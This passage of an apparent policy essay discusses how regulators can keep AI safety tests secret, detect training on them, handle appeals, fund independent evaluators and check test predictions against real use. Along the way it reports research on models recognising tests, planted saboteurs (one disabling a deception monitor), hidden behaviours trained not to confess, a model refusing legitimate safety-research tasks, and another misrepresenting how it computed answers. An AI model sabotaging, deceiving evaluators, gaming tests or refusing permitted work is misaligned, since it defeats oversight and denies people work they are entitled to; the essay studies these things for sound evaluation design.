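Three bits can distinguish at most 8 possibilities, while 600 bits can distinguish at most 2^600, a number with 181 digits. The three reports will partly repeat each other if they cover the same items, and a list of marks is harder to use if the developer has never seen the questions. But the developer can still train several versions of its model and keep the changes that turn failures into passes.

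The difference affects how many attempts a regulator can allow. Suppose the tester draws 200 items at random, and any given unsound model has a 1% chance of passing by luck. The developer gets up to three attempts, is told only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. Its second model can depend only on the first having failed, and its third only on both having failed. The developer could therefore only ever submit three particular models, so if all of them are unsound, the chance that one passes by luck is at most 3%.

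Suppose the tester also reveals the score. A failing model can have up to 200 different scores, and the developer might respond to each with a different second model, so there are up to 200 possible second models and 40,000 possible third ones. The 3% guarantee no longer holds, because some of these models may do very well on these particular items and the scores could lead the developer to them.

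If the regulator reports only pass or fail, it can calculate how many attempts to allow by dividing the risk it will tolerate by the chance that an unsound model passes by luck. If that chance is 1% and the regulator accepts a 5% risk, it can allow five attempts on the same items. The limit has to cover every version the developer submits, including those it never releases. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. With a 1% chance each, 27 unsound models would have up to a 27% chance of producing at least one pass.

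Developers eventually need more than a verdict. The tester can hold back the detailed report until it has replaced the test items, so that the details no longer compromise the test. But if it finds a way around the filters of a product already in use, it should send the developer the attack at once and stop scoring that item.

Regular replacement also limits the damage from leaks that nobody notices. If the tester replaces the oldest 50 of the 200 items after each round, no item stays in use for more than four rounds. The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester should run both on a fixed reference model. If the reference model passes 90% of the old items and 80% of the new ones, a similar drop in the developer's next model doesn't show that it has become worse.

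AILuminate already uses separate prompts for practice and scoring. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. A developer can therefore learn a lot about how its model handles this kind of prompt without exposing any of the scored ones.

### Checking that nobody trained on the test

A regulator that bans training on withheld tests needs a way to detect violations. The easiest is to mark the test items. For example, testers could write 20 fictional scenarios and put a random four-digit room number in each. Later, they would give a new model the beginning of each scenario and ask for the number. A model that wasn't trained on the scenarios has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each number. Its chance of getting at least one right is only 0.2%, so two correct numbers would be almost conclusive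 evidence that a model was trained on the scenarios.

If the testers put different numbers in each organisation's copy of the items, a correct answer also shows whose copy leaked. This matters because the developer may be innocent. An evaluator's employee might have posted the scenarios online, where the developer's software collected them along with other web content.

Wrong answers prove much less, because a model may have trained on a scenario without memorising the number, and a developer that rewrites the scenarios will probably lose the numbers. Marked items also cannot reveal training on the test's scores, because the scores contain none of the test's text.

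An inspector can instead search the training data, but this brings back the privacy problem, since neither side wants to show its material to the other. They could put the data and the test items in an enclave and release only the number of matches. According to the position paper, such a query can establish whether a dataset contains a particular item, but is not enough for a broader search. The query would miss most translations and close copies, as well as any data the developer left out. A regulator could have developers submit a fingerprint of their data when training begins, which would expose later changes but not an omission at the start.

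Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a model was trained as well as the finished result. Apollo's purpose is to catch scheming that is visible during training but hidden by the end. The same methods could help to enforce a ban on training against tests:

- **Tests of checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. If the score on a withheld test jumps from 60% to 90% between two checkpoints while the score on new questions of the same kind stays at 60%, the model has probably been exposed to the test. Gradual exposure, or training on material close enough to raise both scores, would be harder to spot.
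- **Inspection of training data.** Inspectors read the examples, exercises and scoring rules that shaped the model. To protect trade secrets, the developer could share only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Inspectors would then miss anything outside that slice.
- **Review of decisions.** The developer records each warning sign it saw during training and what it did in response. This could reveal staff who kept adding exercises until a particular failure disappeared, even if no test item ever entered the data. It depends on the developer keeping an honest record.

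In Apollo's simplest arrangement for testing checkpoints, the evaluator sends its tests to the developer, which runs them and returns the results. This would reveal a withheld test to the developer, so the evaluator would have to use an enclave or set aside some items that it is willing to reveal.

Developers will worry about their secrets leaking, and Apollo accepts that the risk depends on the kind of secret. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so inspectors can work on the developer's own computers with a limit on how much data leaves. But a new training method may fit in a few sentences, and an inspector who has read it cannot forget it, so Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements to protect such methods.

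Apollo expects these assessments to cause little delay, because inspectors can work during training. It plans to carry them out itself, so it would benefit if they were adopted. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how much repeated adjustment during training is too much, and a rule against excessive adjustment would be hard to enforce until that is known.

None of these checks would reliably catch an engineer who writes exercises similar to a test they remember. A colleague might notice, which is a reason to protect employees who report violations.

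### How a developer can contest a secret test

A developer whose model fails a secret test may have been treated unfairly. The tester might have used the wrong version of the model, connected a tool badly or written a grader that marks good answers as bad. The model might also have failed by chance.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, would avoid much of this by making safety benchmarks public and interpretable. He helped found the US government's testing centre and now runs an AI company. Publishing the standard and the method, as the previous section proposed, would do part of what he wants. But if every scored item is public too, the regulator loses its means of detecting models that have learned the test.

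The position paper suggests accrediting evaluators, so that an outside body vouches for the quality of tests the public cannot read. It also suggests varying secrecy by subject, with more openness where national security is not involved. Accreditation would show that an evaluator is generally competent, but a developer that has just failed a test needs someone to review its particular case.

A small panel of independent experts could check a withheld test for mistakes. Its members would see the items, the grader and the full record of the test, and tell the developer whether they had found a mistake, without describing the items. The EU already lets outside lawyers and experts read confidential documents on a developer's behalf. The panel should also be able to take evidence from the developer, which often knows its model best. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic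 said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The position paper's answer is that developers can give evaluators more information about the model without seeing the test.

A sound model that fails by chance should get a new test on fresh items, but an automatic second chance would also help unsound models. The earlier example had 800 sound models that pass 95% of the time and 200 unsound ones that pass 20% of the time. The table shows the effect of different rights of appeal, assuming that every developer whose model fails uses them and that the tests are independent.

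| Right of appeal | Sound models rejected | Unsound models passed | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 95% |
| One new test | 2 | 72 | 91.7% |
| Two new tests, and the model must pass both | about 4 | about 46 | 94.5% |

Requiring two passes corrects nine out of ten unfair rejections and reduces confidence only slightly. But it uses up two more sets of items, so the regulator could charge the developer for them and refund the fee if the appeal succeeds.

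### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

Evaluators' independence matters more when tests are secret, because the public has to trust their account of the tests. At present, evaluators mostly depend on the companies they test. The position paper notes that external evaluations take place under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation. It adds that a badly designed legal duty could give evaluators too much power over developers and leave models poorly protected.

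NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) shows the effect on one recent test. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before its release, but it received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, and the public knows this only because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions.

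Even evaluators that take no fees have ties to developers. METR said in one report that free use of AI companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed the safety of nuclear systems, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths in their careers. When a test is withheld, these ties also create a risk that someone will mention a question to a friend at a developer.

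In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed interest in a similar arrangement. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

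Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to get useful results from such promises. Access produces little evidence if the developer decides what evaluators look at. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A mandate could let evaluators choose which models and records to examine, require them to list every request the developer refused, and let them publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

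Embedded evaluators are well placed to check whether developers obey a ban on training with certain tests, because they can see the training data and talk to the people who use it. But a regulator should have someone else hold the withheld test, because embedded evaluators would spend every day with the engineers who must not learn its contents.

How evaluators are paid matters as much as where they work. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, an evaluator with a reputation for failing models may lose business. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) welcomes the proposed US FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for independent verification and attract more experts. More competition among evaluators would not remove this conflict of interest while developers remain the customers. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all large developers, assign evaluators from an accredited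 list and pay them the same amount whatever the result.

Government evaluators avoid the problem of fees, but they are still open to influence. An article in Tech Policy Press says the US centre's evaluations "are not independent of industry influence", and calls for research capacity outside both the industry and the intelligence community. The centre relies on voluntary agreements with the companies it tests. Officials reportedly asked its staff to answer informally to a White House office, so it may also face political pressure. A centre that held secret tests would be easier to trust if its director had a fixed term, its budget did not depend on the companies' cooperation, and an outside panel could examine any verdict.

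## Checking that tests predict behaviour in use

An independent evaluator may learn little about how a model will behave with customers, even if it keeps its questions secret. Some AI safety researchers therefore ask of any test of a model's conduct whether the model could have fooled it, and whether the test detects faults that researchers have planted in similar models. Once a model is in use, a regulator can also compare the test's predictions with how the model actually behaved.

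Outside reviewers think current models may be able to fool the tests. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and thought it presented most of the evidence clearly. METR's main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misconduct, because the model knew it was being tested and this may have weakened the results.

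Apollo Research tested two early versions of the same model in January 2026. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* expresses a similar doubt about GPT-5, which reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of runs and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo therefore could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than in use.

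### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can check a safety test by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether evaluators notice, much as airports check their security staff by sending people through with fake weapons. This also gives a rough estimate of how often unsound models pass.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were harmless, and three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. When one of the saboteurs was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, its fix was to switch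 off the monitor's ability to detect deception.

Petri, the automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study them and Petri's results, and correctly identified all five models. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual conversations, including written statements of their intentions, but averaging the scores hid it. A regulator should therefore ask evaluators to read the most suspicious conversations themselves.

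Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging but weak evidence. An audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90%, researchers would have to catch 29 out of 29. These saboteurs were also easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage or to behave well when they recognised a test. But even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

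Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

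An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many different text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these planted faults an accidental one would resemble, so a test that catches 85% of planted faults might catch far fewer real ones.

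Tools for looking inside the models did not reliably help. They helped somewhat with the easiest targets, but one tool meant to make models more honest cut the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. With Petri's records, the investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. A single detection rate hides such differences, so a mandate should require evaluators to report results for each type of fault and each method of planting it.

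### The AI Security Institute's case study

Britain's AI Security Institute checked whether its tests looked like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers built the simulation on Petri and copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code to make it more realistic.

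The team compared the simulation with records of their own staff working with Claude Code. An AI model summarised the tasks in those records, and the team ran the same tasks in the simulation. Since the tasks matched, any sign that the simulation wasn't real had to come from its imitation users and tools. They then compared the records with the sabotage scenarios, where the task itself could also arouse suspicion.

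The team measured prompted awareness by asking models directly whether a transcript was a test. In one version, a model saw two transcripts and chose the one more likely to be a test. In another, it read a single transcript as its own previous conversation and then said whether it was a test. The team measured unprompted awareness by having an AI reviewer search the models' replies and visible reasoning for any mention of testing. People then checked the passages it flagged.

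On ordinary tasks, the Claude models could barely tell the simulation from the records. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all three Claude models could tell the sabotage scenarios from the records, often because the stakes were unusually high. The table shows the results for unprompted awareness and misconduct.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning | Confirmed sabotage | Refusals to help with safety research |
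|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Generally lower than the two newer Claude models | Generally lower than the two newer Claude models | None | Few |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% | None | Frequent |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% | None | Frequent |
| GPT-5 | 0% | Reasoning not visible to the testers | None | Few |

The testers recorded no unprompted mentions of being tested from GPT-5, but they had little text to search because they could not read its reasoning and it wrote little while using tools. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at recognising them when asked, so a regulator who looked only at unprompted mentions would have wrongly ranked Sonnet 4.5 as the better of the two at recognising tests.

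A test result can still be useful when the task itself makes the model suspect a test. If a company gave the model the same sensitive job in actual use, the model might suspect a test there too and behave as well as it did in the original test. But companies do not yet give models many such jobs, so the institute has no real cases to compare. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it.

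One finding did reappear in real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to reformat some descriptions of test scenarios for the institute's staff, and objected to helping with research on deception. In a second case, it refused to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use, until a researcher explained why the work mattered. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and most of the study measured how realistic the tests looked to the models, not how well the tests predicted misconduct.

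### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has compared predictions with later behaviour directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, deleting the old model's reply.
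3. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
4. Use AI graders to count each kind of misconduct in the new replies. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, use the same graders to count misconduct in the new model's real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. Its forecasts of misconduct rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

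The method also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. OpenAI itself says that error rates on those prompts do not represent average use.

For GPT-5.4, the team compared its forecasts with a simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misconduct would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and no better overall on the main statistical measure. It was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons where the rate changed a lot. Developers most need forecasts in these cases, though nobody knows in advance which they will be.

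The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 again in simulation, using its own past conversations. Most of the error remained, so the cause was a difference between the simulated and real systems, not a change in what users asked. The researchers say they have since fixed what they think was the main difference.

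The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, when the model was already public but nobody on the team had looked at the results. A regulator could prevent any doubt by having developers submit their forecasts before release and having someone else compare them with the results.

Replayed conversations are also much harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the traditional evaluations.

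The same graders produce both the forecast and the later count, so if they miss half of a model's lies each time, the two figures will match but both will be half the true rate. Some graders also depend on the model's written reasoning staying informative.

The method cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also contain no examples of uses that begin only when a new model or tool arrives. The main study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, and simulated one reply at a time.

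Agents pose a further difficulty, because replaying their work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents. At first, an AI judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could consult the original record, the program files, past tool responses and read-only network services.

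Regulators and outside researchers rarely have recent private conversations to replay, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider could use such a collection for a rough check, but it contains little about how people use agents now.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose tests predict that an agent will fail in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, but a review of 200,000 randomly chosen tasks in real use finds 60 failures instead of the expected 20 or so. The observed rate is 3 per 10,000, with a 95% range of about 2.3 to 3.9. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the predicted rate, so the prediction was too low.

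This conclusion assumes that the test measured the failure rate precisely. If the prediction came from 2 failures in 20,000 test tasks, its 95% range would be about 0.1 to 3.6 per 10,000, and the 60 failures would not clearly contradict it. A prediction based on 100 failures in a million tasks would have a narrower range, about 0.8 to 1.2 per 10,000. Developers should therefore state a range as well as a rate, and the regulator should decide before the comparison how large an error it will accept.

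The regulator should first have people check the 60 cases. If reviewers wrongly counted 1 in 5,000 successful tasks as a failure, that would explain all 40 extra cases. The regulator should also check whether most of the failures came from one customer, since repeated failures with the same cause would make the range too narrow.

If the 60 failures are real and widely spread, the regulator should stop relying on the test's predicted rate when deciding on releases. For the current model, it should use the observed rate and ask whether 3.9 failures per 10,000 would still be acceptable. If not, the developer has to restrict the agent or add safeguards while it looks for the cause. The regulator also needs to review other models that were approved based on the same test.

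Sometimes a test predicts the wrong failure rate because its mix of tasks is unrealistic. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 short tasks and 5.5 per 10,000 long ones. If 10% of the test tasks are long, the test will predict 1 failure per 10,000 tasks. If half of customers' tasks are long, the real rate will be 3 per 10,000. The developer can correct the test by including more long tasks.

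Replaying the failed tasks in the test environment can help identify other causes. If the agent fails there too, the original test probably left out that kind of task. If it succeeds, the customers' tools may differ from the simulated ones, or the agent may have recognised the simulation. Multiplying future predictions by three would be a mistake, because the next model may have a different problem. The regulator should not trust the repaired test's rates until the test has predicted the next model's failures on new data.

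A test that fails this comparison can still help find faults. A review of 200,000 tasks is too small to check a test's predictions about very rare events.

### Training on the cases that monitoring finds

Developers want to use the failures they find after release to improve the next model. But if they train on every flagged case, the number of flags becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 real failures a month, the developer trains on all of them, and the next version produces 100 flags a month. The model may fail 90% less often, or it may fail as often as before in ways that the detector now misses. The developer can't tell which from the detector's results alone, as in the experiments on training against monitors.

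A developer can reduce the problem by using a signal only to search for failures. OpenAI has AI reviewers look for conversations in which a user's mood gets worse, then examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It says it does not use mood as a training target. A model trained to keep users cheerful might learn to flatter them, and a worsening mood would no longer help find failures. Cases found this way could still enter training, so the developer also needs to keep some cases out of training.

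A developer could group failures into families with the same cause, such as overspending under time pressure or deleting files the agent cannot identify. From 50 families, it could choose 10 at random and keep them out of training. Reserving whole families matters because a model trained on one case may learn to handle its near copies. Choosing at random stops the developer from reserving only the families it expects to improve anyway.

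Reserved families show whether the improvement extends beyond the training cases, but not whether the detector still works. To check the detector, people have to review a random sample of tasks or check records of what the agent actually did, and keep those results out of training too. The table shows how to interpret the evidence together.

| Flags in the 40 trained families | Flags in the 10 reserved families | Failures found by separate review | Likely explanation |
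|---|---|---|---|
| Down 90% | Unchanged | Down only in the trained families | The model has learned to handle those cases |
| Down 90% | Down 70% | Down by similar amounts | The model behaves better in general |
| Down 90% | Down 70% | Unchanged | The detector no longer sees many failures |

If each reserved family causes 30 failures a month and training would prevent 80% of them, delaying repairs to 10 families for three months allows 720 avoidable failures. That may be acceptable if the failures are badly worded emails, but not if they are wrong doses of medicine. The developer should immediately repair families that could cause serious harm, under a rule written before it randomly chooses which families to reserve. The reserved families will then provide little direct evidence about the most serious faults.

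The developer can contain some reserved faults without training on them. For example, it could require a person to approve every large payment, and test the agent's underlying behaviour in a simulation without that step. This would protect customers, though they would have to approve more payments. After the three months, the developer can train on the reserved families and reserve some of the new ones that monitoring has found since.

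### Models that learn in use

A model's weights normally stay the same between updates. Even a chatbot that remembers a customer's name does so by looking it up in stored notes. A model that learned continually would adjust its weights as people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results for such a model would gradually become out of date.

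It gives the example of a programming assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Users who object often have legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from how satisfied they are, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also pick up hacking knowledge from security specialists, or lose some of its safety training, because the same weights hold both its skills and its refusals.

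An average failure rate could then hide a growing problem. In the earlier example, the 60 failures in 200,000 tasks might consist of 10 in the first 100,000 and 50 in the second. The prediction of 1 in 10,000 would have been right for the first half, but the failure rate in the second half would have been five times as high. Developers would have to report failures by date and keep copies of the model from different times, so that investigators could tell when its behaviour changed.

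The Oxford piece suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, re-testing it automatically when it exceeds those limits, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. It also suggests separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour, and giving regulators a continuous view of how the model behaves. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

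Frequent testing creates a problem because a model that learns from every interaction may also learn from the tests. Testers could avoid this by copying the model at regular intervals, testing the copy with learning switched off and then deleting it. If a separate version learned from each customer, testers would have to sample from thousands of versions and prioritise those with the most powerful tools.

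The Oxford piece predicted in January 2026 that this kind of learning was some way off for the most advanced models. A mandate written now can still allow for it by tying re-tests to measured changes in a model's weights and behaviour, as well as to new releases.
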